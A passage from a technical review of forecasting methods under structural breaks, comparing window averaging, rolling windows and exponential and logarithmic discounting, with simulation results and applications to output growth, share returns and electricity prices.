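Another of their methods, closer to window averaging, treats each possible starting date as a model with a break at that date and weights the forecasts by how well the models explain the data. When every model had the same prior probability, the method's MSFE after a break in one design was 14.4% below the expanding window's, close to the 16.2% reduction from the best possible mix. In stable series, it raised the MSFE by 2% to 3%. Giving the no-break model a prior probability of 70% limited that increase to about 0.3% at most, but also reduced the gain after the break to 8.6%. Weighting the windows this way can therefore make averaging respond much more strongly to a large break, but the forecaster still has to decide how much accuracy to give up in stable periods.

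In twelve real applications, including output growth, inflation, interest rates and share returns, the expanding window was often the hardest to beat. For core inflation and share returns in the United States, no method was materially better in either 1976–89 or 1990–2003. The trade-off was clearer for the three-month Treasury bill rate, where a ten-year rolling window had an RMSFE 2.7% higher than the expanding window's in the earlier period and 25.3% lower in the later one. The cautious mix's RMSFE was 0.7% higher than the expanding window's in the earlier period and 7.0% lower in the later one.

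### When the break has only just happened

Standard tests can't find a break in the last few observations, so some forecasters monitor the model continuously. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, simulated a forecaster who checks every period whether the model's accumulated errors are too large. After an alarm, she waits five periods, then gradually moves weight from the model fitted on all the data to one fitted on data since the alarm.

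They compared this with methods that don't try to detect a break. Forecasting began at observation 100, the break came at 110 and the test ended at 150. The table shows RMSFEs relative to using all the data, for a model with an intercept and one lag.

| Intercept changes from 0 to | Monitoring, fast version | Rolling window of 20 | Rolling window of 60 | Average of all windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
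| 0 (no break) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Monitoring never made forecasts less accurate, but it reacted too slowly to improve them much. Averaging beat the 60-observation window after every break and lost less accuracy when there was no break. The 20-observation window was clearly better after the largest break but clearly worse when there was none. Shortening the window is probably the better choice when a forecaster is confident that a large break has just occurred, and averaging when they only suspect one.

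Breaks may also recur. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, analysed a mean that shifts at random dates, with each shift adding to the last. If q is the average variance that the shifts add per period, the MSFE from using all T observations grows roughly as qT/3. Averaging over every window lowers this to 7qT/54, which is 61% less. A rolling window of m observations gives qm/3, which doesn't grow with T.

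By these formulas, averaging over all windows is about as good as using a rolling window that covers 39% of the data. A much shorter window should do better, unless it is so short that noise dominates. In the simulations, a rolling window of 20 also beat averaging. When shifts of up to one noise standard deviation came every ten periods on average, its relative RMSFE was 0.41, compared with 0.60 for averaging. When they came every hundred periods, it was 0.88, compared with 0.90.

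That ranking depends on the shifts accumulating. If each break instead moves the series to a new random level around a fixed centre, data do not become more misleading with age. Eklund and colleagues show that in this case the all-data, rolling and averaged forecasts become equally accurate as the sample and the rolling window grow.

### Leaving out the worst windows

Most of the loss after a large break comes from giving equal weight to dozens of windows that are far too long. Tian and Anderson (2014), in *Forecast combinations under structural break uncertainty*, propose unequal weights. One version favours windows with more recent data. The other bases the weights on a test for breaks that works backwards from the newest observation. In simulated series with breaks, the second version beat a procedure that used the same test to choose a single window.

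Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, keep equal weights but restrict the windows. They first test for a break and use all the data if they find none. If they find one, they calculate a 95% confidence set for its date and average only the forecasts from windows that start just after a date in that set. The larger the break, the narrower this set usually is, so the method averages over many windows after a small break and comes close to using a single post-break window after a large one.

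The example with 5 observations after the break shows how much this could help. If the confidence set leaves windows of 5 to 15 observations, their average has an MSFE of 1.282 at λ = 1, compared with 1.721 for the average of all windows from 5 to 100. At λ = 0.2, the narrower average is worse, at 1.098 against 1.046, but a break that small would rarely produce such a narrow set.

The method typically performed well against the alternatives in Altansukh and Osborn's simulations and forecasts of US productivity growth when they used likelihood ratios to build the set of possible break dates. The more common confidence interval, from Bai's work, tends to contain the true date less often than it should. They also kept the usual minimum of 10% of the sample after any break, which rules out the five-observation window in this example.

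## How fast should old observations lose weight?

Averaging over windows softens the abrupt cut-off of a single window. A forecaster can also down-weight old data directly with an observation discount factor, γ. In a weighted average of T observations, the observation k periods old gets the weight (1 − γ)γ^k/(1 − γ^T), where dividing by 1 − γ^T makes the weights sum to one. In a regression, the forecaster multiplies each squared residual by γ^k before minimising their sum.

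### Half-life and effective sample size

A value such as 0.95 is hard to interpret on its own, but there are two helpful ways to read it. The half-life is the age at which an observation's weight has halved, which is ln 0.5/ln γ. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same estimation variance. If the noise variance is 1, a weighted average has a variance equal to the sum of its squared weights. In a long record that sum is (1 − γ)²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), or (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so the effective sample size is

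(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.95, the half-life is about 13.5 periods and the effective sample size is 39. For γ = 0.99, the half-life is about 69 periods and the effective sample size is about 199. With only 100 observations, the effective sizes are 38 and 92, because they cannot exceed the number of observations. The appropriate γ also depends on the length of a period. A γ of 0.95 per month is the same as 0.86 per quarter, so a value that suits monthly data will be far too low for daily data.

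The variance of an equally weighted average keeps falling as data accumulate, but the variance of a discounted average with a fixed γ levels off at (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the noise variance. After 1,000 observations, the equally weighted average has a variance of 0.001 times the noise variance, compared with 0.026 for γ = 0.95. As Pesaran and Pick point out, discounting can therefore help only by reducing bias. If the process never changes, using γ = 0.95 permanently adds 2.6% of the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error.

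A rolling window of 39 observations has the same variance as discounting with γ = 0.95, and the average age of the data is 19 periods in both. Discounting puts more weight on the newest observations and still gives a little to very old ones.

### Drift gives exponential weights

Exponential weights are the best choice when the mean drifts at random. Suppose it takes a small random step every period, with variance q relative to the noise. Let p be the mean squared error of the forecaster's estimate of the mean just before a new observation arrives. The observation has an error variance of 1, so she should move her estimate towards it by a fraction p/(1 + p). Her mean squared error falls to p/(1 + p), and then the next step of the drift adds q. In the long run the two effects balance:

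p = p/(1 + p) + q

The fraction is then constant. Calling it 1 − γ, each new forecast is γ times the old forecast plus (1 − γ) times the newest observation, which produces exponential weights. Substituting p = (1 − γ)/γ gives

q = (1 − γ)²/γ

The ratio of drift to noise determines the best γ. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011) notes that the usual values of 0.95 to 0.99 imply very slow drift. A γ of 0.95 is best when the mean typically moves by 0.05 noise standard deviations a period, and 0.98 is best when it moves by 0.02. If it moved by 0.22, the best γ would be 0.80. The exponential form is only approximate when the record is short and γ is close to 1.

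Occasional random shifts that accumulate affect a weighted average just as steady drift does if they add the same variance per period. This is why Eklund and colleagues found that exponential weights had the lowest MSFE under such shifts, ahead of rolling windows and window averaging. The advantage over a well-chosen window is small. For the drift that makes γ = 0.95 optimal, exponential weights have an MSFE of 1.053, compared with 1.061 for the best rolling window, which has about 34 observations.

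When the mean changes smoothly and predictably, a different shape of weights works better. If the mean rises in a straight line, the bias depends only on the average age of the data, so exponential weights and a rolling window with the same variance do equally well. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal bandwidth selection for forecasting under parameter instability* that triangular weights, which fall in a straight line to zero, are the best of all straight-line shapes when parameters change smoothly. Their formula implies that these weights lower the avoidable part of the MSFE by about 8% compared with the best rolling window.

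### One break gives a step

After a single break, the old observations are all as informative as one another, and so are the new ones. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in a later version of *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show that the best weights therefore take one value for every observation before the break and another for every observation after it.

Let n₁ observations come before the break and n₂ after it, and let P be the total weight on the old ones. Spreading the weight evenly within each period gives

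MSFE = 1 + λ²P² + P²/n₁ + (1 − P)²/n₂

Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives (1 − P)/n₂ = P/n₁ + λ²P. The left-hand side is the weight on each new observation, w₂, and P/n₁ is the weight on each old one, w₁. So w₂ = w₁(1 + n₁λ²), and since all the weights sum to one,

w₁ = 1/(T + n₁n₂λ²) and w₂ = (1 + n₁λ²)/(T + n₁n₂λ²)

Putting these back into the MSFE reduces it to 1 + w₂.

In the running example, 95 observations come before the break and 5 after it. With λ = 1, each new observation counts 96 times as much as an old one, and the MSFE is 1 + 96/575, or 1.167. The best mix of the all-data and post-break averages in the previous section has the same MSFE because it is the same forecast. The old data still have 17% of the total weight, although each old observation has less than 0.2%.

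As with that mix, getting the date wrong does more harm than getting the size wrong. If the forecaster thinks λ is 0.5 when it is really 1, her MSFE rises from 1.167 to 1.255. If she has the size right but thinks the break came 10 observations ago instead of 5, it rises to 1.380. According to Pesaran and colleagues, in large samples uncertainty about the date affects the weights in proportion to 1/T, while uncertainty about the size affects them only in proportion to 1/T².

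A change in noise at the break changes how much weight old observations should get relative to new ones. If only the noise changes, and its standard deviation doubles, each old observation should count four times as much as a new one.

### Two breaks can favour the oldest data

With two breaks, the best weights need not fall with age. In a 100-observation example from Pesaran and colleagues, the mean was 0.5 noise standard deviations below its present level for the first 30 observations, 1.5 above it for the next 30, and at its present level for the last 40. The best weights are 1.36% for each of the oldest observations, 0.46% for each of the middle ones and 1.13% for each of the newest.

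The oldest data are too low and the middle data too high, so with the right weights their biases cancel out. The forecaster can then use all 100 observations to average out the noise, with almost no bias. Her MSFE is 1.011, compared with 1.025 from the last 40 observations and 1.100 from weighting all 100 equally. This shows that an observation's age is only a proxy for its relevance, although few forecasters would know both breaks well enough to choose such weights.

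### An unknown break date gives a logarithmic curve

Suppose the forecaster expects one large break but has no idea when it happened. If she knew that n₂ observations had come since, she would give each of them a weight of about 1/n₂ and ignore the rest. She can instead average these weights over every possible date, treating all dates as equally likely. An observation k periods old counts only when n₂ is at least k + 1, so its average weight is

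(1/T)(1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/T)

This is close to ln(T/k)/T. Numbering the observations from oldest to newest, so that t = T − k, the weights are proportional to

−log(1 − t/T)

Pesaran and colleagues derive this curve by integration and call the resulting weights robust optimal weights. The formula gives the newest observation infinite weight, so they replace that weight with log T and then rescale all the weights to sum to one. If the sample is large, the weights do not depend on the size of the break.

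An equal average over all window lengths from 1 to T gives the same curve. An observation k periods old is in every window of at least k + 1 observations, and its weight in a window of length v is 1/v, so its average weight is exactly the sum above. Window averaging therefore suits a forecaster who thinks a large break could have happened at any time.

The table shows the weight on single observations in a record of 100.

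| Weights | Newest | 10th newest | 25th newest | 50th newest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all windows | 5.19% | 2.36% | 1.41% | 0.71% | 0.01% |
| Logarithmic | 4.54% | 2.38% | 1.41% | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| γ = 0.95 | 5.03% | 3.17% | 1.47% | 0.41% | 0.03% |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.58% | 1.44% | 1.24% | 0.96% | 0.58% |

The first two rows differ only for the newest few observations. With 100 observations, γ = 0.95 gives a fairly similar curve, but the curves diverge as the record grows. The logarithmic curve stretches with the record, and its effective sample size is always about half the number of observations. The variance of the estimate therefore falls towards zero, unlike with a fixed γ, but the estimate reacts more and more slowly if the mean keeps drifting.

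### When discounting beats window averaging

The next table completes the running example, with 5 of the 100 observations after the break. The window average again uses lengths from 5 to 100.

| Size of shift (λ) | Step weights, break known | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | Logarithmic weights | Average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.040 | 1.050 | 1.045 | 1.045 | 1.046 |
| 0.5 | 1.113 | 1.175 | 1.224 | 1.181 | 1.194 |
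| 1 | 1.167 | 1.623 | 1.862 | 1.666 | 1.721 |

Whether discounting beats window averaging depends on γ and on the size of the break. Averaging has a lower MSFE than discounting with γ = 0.95 when the break is smaller than about 0.28, and a lower MSFE than discounting with γ = 0.99 when the break is larger than about 0.22. Otherwise, discounting has the lower MSFE.

Pesaran and Pick found the same reversal with 10 observations after the break. However, the discounting formula in their 2010 working paper counts the last observation before the break as a post-break observation, which slightly overstates how well discounting performs. For λ = 1, they report an advantage of 0.164 for γ = 0.95 over window averaging, but the correct figure is 0.129.

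All the smooth curves do badly after the largest shift because they must still give old data substantial weight in case nothing has changed.

### When the forecaster has to estimate the change

Pesaran and colleagues simulated forecasters who had to estimate γ or the break from the data. The table shows MSFEs over 10,000 repetitions, relative to weighting all 100 observations equally. In the drift columns, the mean moved at random at the speed that makes the stated γ optimal. In the other columns, it shifted once, after observation 95.

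| Method | Drift, γ = 0.80 | Drift, γ = 0.95 | Break, λ = 0.5 | Break, λ = 1 | Break, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, estimated γ | 0.469 | 0.974 | 0.992 | 0.944 | 0.666 |
| Step, estimated break | 0.526 | 1.058 | 1.022 | 0.826 | 0.320 |
| Logarithmic, any date | 0.626 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.867 | 0.775 |
| Logarithmic, last quarter only | 0.471 | 0.988 | 0.912 | 0.701 | 0.473 |
| Average of windows | 0.649 | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.900 | 0.830 |

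Estimating the form of change helps when the change is large. Step weights were best after the largest break, and exponential weights were best under the fastest drift. When the change was small, logarithmic weights did better than either, even under drift, where exponential weights are best in theory. Errors in the estimated γ increased forecast error more than using the wrong weight shape did.

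The fourth row shows the results for a forecaster who assumes that the break came in the last quarter of the record, but not in the last 2%. She gives no weight to data from before the last quarter and weights the rest along a logarithmic curve. This method was by far the best after breaks of 0.5 and 1, but her assumption was correct in those simulations. A rough idea of the break's date can evidently be more useful than a formal estimate of it.

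### Setting γ

Many forecasters use a conventional value such as 0.95 or 0.99. This adds no estimation error, but the value may be far from the best one for a particular series.

A second way is to fit a model of random drift by maximum likelihood, which estimates q and therefore γ. When noise dominates the drift, a change in one period tends to reverse in the next, and the strength of that reversal identifies γ. The method needs a fairly long record. In Pesaran and colleagues' simulations with a true γ of 0.95 and 50 observations, using the true γ lowered the MSFE by 1% compared with equal weights, but using an estimated γ raised it by 4%. With 200 observations, the true γ lowered the MSFE by 12% and the estimated γ lowered it by 11%.

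The third way to choose γ is cross-validation, which works as it does for windows and requires no model of the change. Again, there can be too few past forecasts to choose well. In samples of 100 observations with a small break near the end, Pesaran and colleagues chose the discount rate for a regression from its last 25 forecasts, and the MSFE was 12% higher than with equal weights.

Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, give theoretical support for cross-validation. They weight past observations using a kernel, which sets the shape of the weights, and a bandwidth, H, which sets how far that shape stretches into the past. A flat kernel gives a rolling window of H observations, and an exponential one gives discounting with γ = e^(−1/H). They prove that in large samples, for several kinds of trend and drift,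 choosing H by cross-validation gives forecasts about as good as those from the best fixed H, even if the forecaster doesn't know which kind she faces.

A recent break is the exception, as it is when choosing a window. With independent noise, the chosen rolling window shrinks to the post-break data only after roughly √(3T)/λ periods. For the wholesaler, with 120 months of orders, that is about 9 months for a large jump (λ = 2) and 38 months for a small one (λ = 0.5). Her jump happened 12 months ago, so the method would probably have reacted to it if it was large but not if it was small. In the running example, with λ = 1, the wait is about 17 periods and only 5 have passed.

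Giraitis and colleagues also simulated forecasts of observations 101 to 200 in a range of series. The table shows three of these series, with MSFEs relative to that of a forecast using the average of all past data.

| Series | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.80 | γ from cross-validation | Average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.003 | 1.040 | 1.234 | 1.085 | 1.003 |
| Mean rises by 1 at observation 100 | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.861 | 0.791 | 0.848 |
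| Random walk | 0.562 | 0.192 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.619 |

Cross-validation raised the MSFE by 8.5% when nothing changed, and it did slightly worse than γ = 0.95 after the break. Its strength is in avoiding very large errors. For the random walk, where the last value is the best forecast, the MSFE with γ = 0.95 was more than four times as high as with cross-validation.

Giraitis and colleagues found the same pattern in one-quarter-ahead forecasts of 97 US economic series. They measured MSFE relative to a model that predicts each value from the previous one. With γ = 0.95, the median ratio was 1.015, but the mean was 2.0 because the forecasts were much less accurate than the benchmark on some series. Choosing γ by cross-validation lowered the median to 0.979 and the mean to 0.883.

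The estimate of γ can be low even when the process hasn't changed. If a stable series has autocorrelated noise, recent values help to predict the next one, so discounting can improve the forecast. Giraitis and colleagues show that it does so when each noise value depends on the previous one with a coefficient above 1/3. In a simulated series with a coefficient of 0.7 and a constant mean, tuned exponential weights lowered the MSFE by 37%, while a tuned rolling window lowered it by 4%. A forecaster who models the autocorrelation separately would need less discounting.

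Tuning γ on the whole record can also be a mistake if its best value has changed. Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios's *Adaptive forecasting* describes software that chooses γ from the latest 50 forecasts by default, whereas standard programs usually use the full history. An estimate of γ from 50 forecasts reflects a change in the process sooner but is noisier.

### Pooling several discount factors

A forecaster who is unsure which γ to use can fit the model with several values and average the forecasts. For the wholesaler's ten years of orders, γ = 0.90 gives a forecast of 107.2, 0.95 gives 104.6 and 0.99 gives 101.6. The equally weighted average of the three forecasts is 104.5.

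The values of γ should be spaced by half-life, because equal steps in γ change the half-life by very different amounts. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 lengthens the half-life from 6.6 periods to 7.3, while raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the half-life from 34 periods to 69.

When the model is a simple average, pooling the forecasts is the same as averaging the weight curves. The averaged curve falls by a large percentage per observation at first, where the low values of γ dominate, and by smaller percentages later, so it isn't exponential. With 100 observations, pooling 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 gives the newest observation 5.5% of the weight, the 50th newest 0.48% and the oldest 0.20%. Using γ = 0.95 alone gives the oldest 0.03%. Pooling many values, with half-lives rising by a constant factor, would make the weights roughly inversely proportional to age over the middle range of ages. In a regression,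 pooling forecasts is only approximately the same as averaging the weight curves, because each γ also changes how the predictors are weighted.

The table gives the exact MSFEs for a mean estimated from 100 observations, with a shift of λ = 1 at different dates.

| Break | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | Pool of the three | Average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.053 | 1.026 | 1.011 | 1.024 | 1.018 |
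| 5 observations ago | 1.401 | 1.623 | 1.862 | 1.604 | 1.721 |
| 10 observations ago | 1.174 | 1.382 | 1.732 | 1.381 | 1.511 |
| 30 observations ago | 1.054 | 1.070 | 1.358 | 1.103 | 1.145 |

The pool does about as well as γ = 0.95, the middle value, except after the oldest break. By then γ = 0.95 puts little weight on data from before the break, but the pool's γ = 0.99 member still puts 59% of its weight there. Pooling protects against having chosen 0.99 when there was a break, or 0.90 when there was none, but it is not clearly better than choosing a moderate γ.

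There is little direct evidence on pooling forecasts across several values of γ. Pesaran and colleagues and Giraitis and colleagues test single values of γ, fixed or estimated, and averages over windows, but neither group averages forecasts over several values of γ. The evidence on window averaging is relevant because the two methods give past observations similar weights, although only the pool's memory stays fixed as the record grows.

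She could also weight the members by their recent accuracy, so that the pool shifts towards low values of γ after a break. This adds a second discount factor, for past errors, and tuning it may not be enough to control how fast the weights adjust. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) shows that in one popular scheme the speed also depends on the method used to keep members' weights from reaching zero.

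### Weighting by similarity instead of age

If conditions recur, an old observation from similar conditions may be more useful than a recent one from different conditions. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, tested this on US industrial production in the recession of 2008–2009. They fitted simple models to data from 1950 to 1999, with one weight for recession months and another for expansion months, and used the forecasts for 2000–2007 to choose the ratio of the two weights.

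For forecasts one quarter ahead, cross-validation gave recession months about 11 times the weight of other months. The root mean squared forecast error was 19% lower than with equal weights and 14% lower than with the best single rolling window. For expansions, the improvement over equal weights was at most about 3%, probably because most months are expansions and already dominate an equally weighted estimate.

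These results come from only 18 months of one recession, and the forecasts used to choose the ratio included only 8 recession months. With just 25 years of data, cross-validation sometimes chose extreme ratios, in one case more than 100 to 1, and the forecasts were then worse than with equal weights. The official dates of US recessions come out long after the event, so a forecaster at the time would have had to predict whether the economy was in one. Artemova and colleagues suggest using such a prediction instead of the official dates. Their method can also combine the recession weights with exponential discounting, so that recent recessions count more than distant ones.

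## What happened when windows and discount rates were averaged on real data?

Researchers don't know when breaks occurred in real series or how large they were, so they can only compare how well different methods would have forecast the same outcomes. Window averaging hardly changed the accuracy of share return forecasts, slightly improved GDP forecasts, and cut the errors of some electricity price forecasts by up to 18%.

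### Share returns

Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures contracts for 20 share indices. The records began between 1985 and 2001 and ended in November 2008, during the financial crisis, giving 233 to 1,054 forecasts per index. Every forecast was an average of past returns, so the methods differed only in the weight they gave each past week's return.

Their benchmark was the average return since the last break that Bai and Perron's procedure detected. The window average used ten windows, the shortest 15 weeks long. The table shows each method's RMSFE relative to the benchmark and the number of indices for which the method was significantly better by Diebold and Mariano's test.

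| Method | Relative RMSFE | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Average of windows up to 156 weeks | 0.968 | 8 of 20 |
| Average of windows up to the full record | 0.969 | 9 of 20 |
| All data | 0.970 | 7 of 20 |
| Last 156 weeks | 0.971 | 5 of 20 |
| Last 85 weeks | 0.968 | 6 of 20 |
| Last 15 weeks | 0.987 | 0 of 20 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.969 | 10 of 20 |
| γ = 0.95 | 0.972 | 3 of 20 |

Looking for breaks made the forecasts worse, and almost all the methods that didn't look for them did about equally well. The first window average had the lowest RMSFE, 3.2% below the benchmark's, but only 0.05% below that of a single 85-week window and 0.08% below that of discounting with γ = 0.99. It was not significantly better than either of these for any index, nor was it significantly better than using all the data.

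Pesaran and Pick chose 85 weeks because it is the average length of the ten windows. Shortening a single window from 156 weeks to 85 gave 87% of the improvement from averaging, so most of that small gain came from using more recent data. The 20 indices are also far from 20 independent tests, since 14 of them are European and all of them cover the crash of 2008.

### Output growth

Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth in nine industrial economies from the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Their data began in 1979, and they made forecasts for 1994 to 2009, up to four quarters ahead. The table shows MSFEs relative to those of forecasts that weight all past quarters equally, with each country given the same weight. An asterisk marks an improvement that is significant at the 5% level.

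| Method | One quarter, 1994–2009 | Four quarters, 1994–2009 | One quarter, 2001–2006 | Four quarters, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic weights | 0.915* | 0.993 | 0.962* | 1.101 |
| Average of windows | 0.991* | 1.000 | 0.980* | 0.972* |
| Data after estimated break | 1.191 | 1.074 | 1.021 | 1.329 |
| Step weights, estimated break | 0.974 | 1.069 | 1.000 | 1.356 |
| Discounting, rate tuned by country | 4.389 | 1.507 | 2.129 | 2.874 |
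| Discounting, average of tuned rates | 0.924* | 2.024 | 1.051 | 2.750 |

Logarithmic weights, which assume that a break could have happened at any time, lowered the MSFE by 8.5% one quarter ahead. Using only the data after an estimated break raised it by 19%. Window averaging was safer than either but improved the forecasts very little over the whole period. But in 2001–2006, it was the only method that significantly improved them at every horizon.

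The gap between the first two rows is odd, because the two methods weight past observations almost identically when the forecast is a simple average of them. But these forecasts came from regressions with two coefficients, and the shortest window was 5% of the sample, or about three quarterly observations when forecasting began. Window averaging gives a regression fitted to those three observations as much weight as one fitted to fifteen years of data, which probably explains much of the difference.

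Tuned discounting did worst. Pesaran and colleagues chose each country's discount rate using the 40 quarters before 1994 and then kept it fixed, which produced a one-quarter-ahead MSFE more than four times the benchmark's. Averaging the nine countries' rates and using that average for all of them removed the excess error one quarter ahead but increased it four quarters ahead.

The evidence for logarithmic weights is weaker than the significance levels suggest. The last 12 of the 64 quarters, which include the 2008–2009 recession, account for 56% of the benchmark's squared error in one-quarter-ahead forecasts. The significance test assumes that errors in different countries are independent, but all nine economies went through that recession together. The gains also depend on how the countries are weighted. For forecasts four quarters ahead in 1994–2000, logarithmic weights lowered the MSFE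 by 20% when larger economies counted for more, but by only 3.5% when all nine counted equally.

### Other economic series

Eklund and colleagues (2013) applied their methods to many UK and US economic series, and the results were broadly like those of their simulations. No method was best throughout, but window averaging was sometimes the best.

They also averaged forecasts from three discount factors (γ), 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which few others have tried. In simulations without a break, this pool raised RMSFE by 25% relative to using all the data, while a single γ of 0.95 raised it by only 4%. After a large break, both lowered it by 29%. Even a γ of 0.9 has an effective sample size of only 19, so all three forecasts were noisy in the same way, and averaging them couldn't help much. The pool did better than γ = 0.95 when the mean shifted every few periods. For most economic series, then, a forecaster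 who pools discount factors should include some close to 1.

Clark and McCracken concluded from simulations and several real examples that combining expanding-window and rolling-window forecasts can often improve on either alone. Eklund and colleagues quote another Clark and McCracken study, which ranked methods across many models, variables and horizons. Averaging models was consistently among the best methods, while a fixed rolling window and discounted regression were consistently among the worst.

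There is some evidence that averaging over windows can improve forecasts more than averaging over models. Pesaran and Pick cite forecasts of the Swiss economy by Katrin Assenmacher-Wesche and Pesaran in which it did, and similar results from a model of 26 countries and regions.

### Electricity prices and the moving best window

Most of the evidence on window averaging comes from day-ahead electricity markets, where buyers and sellers bid around noon for power in each of the next day's 24 hours. Prices spike when supplies are tight and can fall below zero when wind and sunshine are plentiful. Forecasters usually fit a separate regression for each hour, using recent prices, the day of the week and official demand forecasts. The estimation window is measured in days.

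*A note on averaging day-ahead electricity price forecasts across calibration windows* (Hubicka, Marcjasz and Weron, 2018) introduced window averaging to electricity price forecasting. Averaging forecasts from windows of 28 to 728 days beat choosing one "optimal" length, and averaging those from a few well-chosen windows was better still.

*Selection of Calibration Windows for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron, 2018) extended the test to three markets: Nord Pool in northern Europe, PJM in the north-eastern United States, and the joint German and Austrian market. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the forecast errors, for the larger of the paper's two models, fitted to prices after a transformation that compresses the spikes.

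| Windows, in days | Nord Pool | PJM | Germany and Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3.345 | Infinite | 7.560 |
| 56 | 2.052 | 3.365 | 5.131 |
| 364 | 2.052 | 3.093 | 4.616 |
| 728 | 2.002 | 3.121 | 4.650 |
| 1,092 | 1.960 | 3.157 | 4.742 |
| Average of all from 56 to 728 | 1.937 | 3.042 | 4.587 |
| Average of 56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 | 1.854 | 2.989 | 4.592 |
| Average of 28, 56, 84, 714, 721 and 728 | 1.925 | Infinite | 4.769 |

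Of the single windows shown, three years was best on Nord Pool and one year was best in the other two markets. The best length can also change within a market. Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022), in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, tested 673 windows on prices from June 2017 to December 2019. In Germany, 56 days gave a lower MAE than two years, although two years had been clearly better in the earlier test. The two studies' models differ, so the change may not be entirely due to the market.

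The best window length also depended on the hour of the day. In *Size Matters*, Fezzi and Mosetti (2020) used forecasts for 2015 to choose a window for each model and hour, then tested those windows on 2016. On Nord Pool, a regression with two coefficients, fitted to the latest six or seven days, was the most accurate of 11 methods in 13 of the 24 hours, all in the daytime or early evening. When it was fitted to 300 days, its MAE in each of those hours was more than twice as high. Models with more coefficients usually needed longer windows, and so did the quieter night hours.

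Fezzi and Mosetti report that choosing windows this way beat a fixed 300-day window in 39 of 48 hours across Nord Pool and Italy. But for each hour they compared the best model under each rule, and they seem to have picked those models using the 2016 results. For 10 o'clock on Nord Pool, for example, they used the two-coefficient regression, although a larger model had been more accurate in 2015. A forecaster at the time could therefore have expected larger errors under either rule.

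### Why six windows can beat 673

Uniejewski and Maciejowska compared forecasts from single windows, the average across all 673 windows, and the average across the six windows of 56 to 728 days that Marcjasz and colleagues had recommended. The table shows MAEs over 916 days.

| Method | Germany | Nord Pool | Spain | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days | 5.34 | 2.21 | 3.18 | 3.67 |
| 728 days | 5.88 | 2.24 | 3.26 | 3.31 |
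| Best single window, in hindsight | 5.14 | 2.16 | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Average of all 673 windows | 5.28 | 2.07 | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| Average of six windows | 5.06 | 1.97 | 2.92 | 3.21 |
| Fitted weights | 4.92 | 1.98 | 2.92 | 3.22 |

The six-window average beat the best single window in all four markets, even though that window was chosen with hindsight. The average of all 673 windows beat it in three.

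Uniejewski and Maciejowska explain that long windows dominate the full average. A model fitted to 727 days gives almost the same forecast as one fitted to 728, so hundreds of the averaged forecasts are nearly identical. Only 57 of the 673 windows are 112 days or shorter, which gives short windows 8% of the weight, compared with half in the set of six.

The choice of windows also changes how much weight recent data get. If the model were a simple average, the latest 56 days would get 8% of the weight in a 728-day window, 21% in the average of all 673 windows and 40% in the average of six. The six-window average therefore discounts old data much faster, but still uses two years of data to steady the estimates. It resembles Clark and McCracken's mix of one long and one short window, and should do well for the same reason.

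A forecaster can also estimate how much weight to give each window. The method in the last row of the table condenses the 673 forecasts into 20 components, then fits a penalised regression that shrinks the weights on less useful components towards zero. On average over the four markets, it cut the MAE by 10.3% compared with the 728-day window, while averaging the six windows cut it by 9.9% and averaging all 673 cut it by 6.6%. It was significantly better than the average of all 673 in every market.

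The small difference between 10.3% and 9.9% suggests that fitting the weights mostly achieved what picking six sensible windows had already done. Fitting removes the need to pick windows, but it can make forecasts much less accurate. On PJM, when Uniejewski and Maciejowska applied a penalised regression directly to all 673 forecasts and set the penalty with the Akaike criterion, the MAE was 21% higher than the 728-day window's.

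### How a short window can wreck an average

Hubicka and colleagues' preferred set included a 28-day window. On the PJM data, this made the larger model's average useless. With the smaller model, the 28-day window had an MAE of 68.4, compared with about 3.3 for the two-year window. Averaging it with five reasonable forecasts gave an MAE of 13.8, and weighting the six by their accuracy on the previous day only reduced this to 10.4. When the shortest window in the set was 56 days instead, the MAE was 3.08.

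The larger model has 14 coefficients, so 28 days provide only two observations for each. Converting the forecasts back into prices then magnifies any mistake, because the transformation is roughly logarithmic for large values and reversing it means taking an exponential. A forecast of 20 on the transformed scale becomes a price of about 240 million. On untransformed prices, the larger model's 28-day window on PJM was poor but not catastrophic, with an MAE of 5.1.

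Averaging over every window from 28 to 728 days limited the harm from the worst window for the smaller model, because that window had only 1/701 of the weight. The average's MAE was 3.23, compared with 3.15 when the windows started at 56 days. A small set of windows therefore has to be chosen more carefully than a large one. Pesaran and Timmermann's minimum of two or three observations per coefficient looks too low here, while a minimum of 56 days, or four observations per coefficient, worked. Taking the median of the six forecasts would also have protected against one extreme forecast.

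### Choosing similar days

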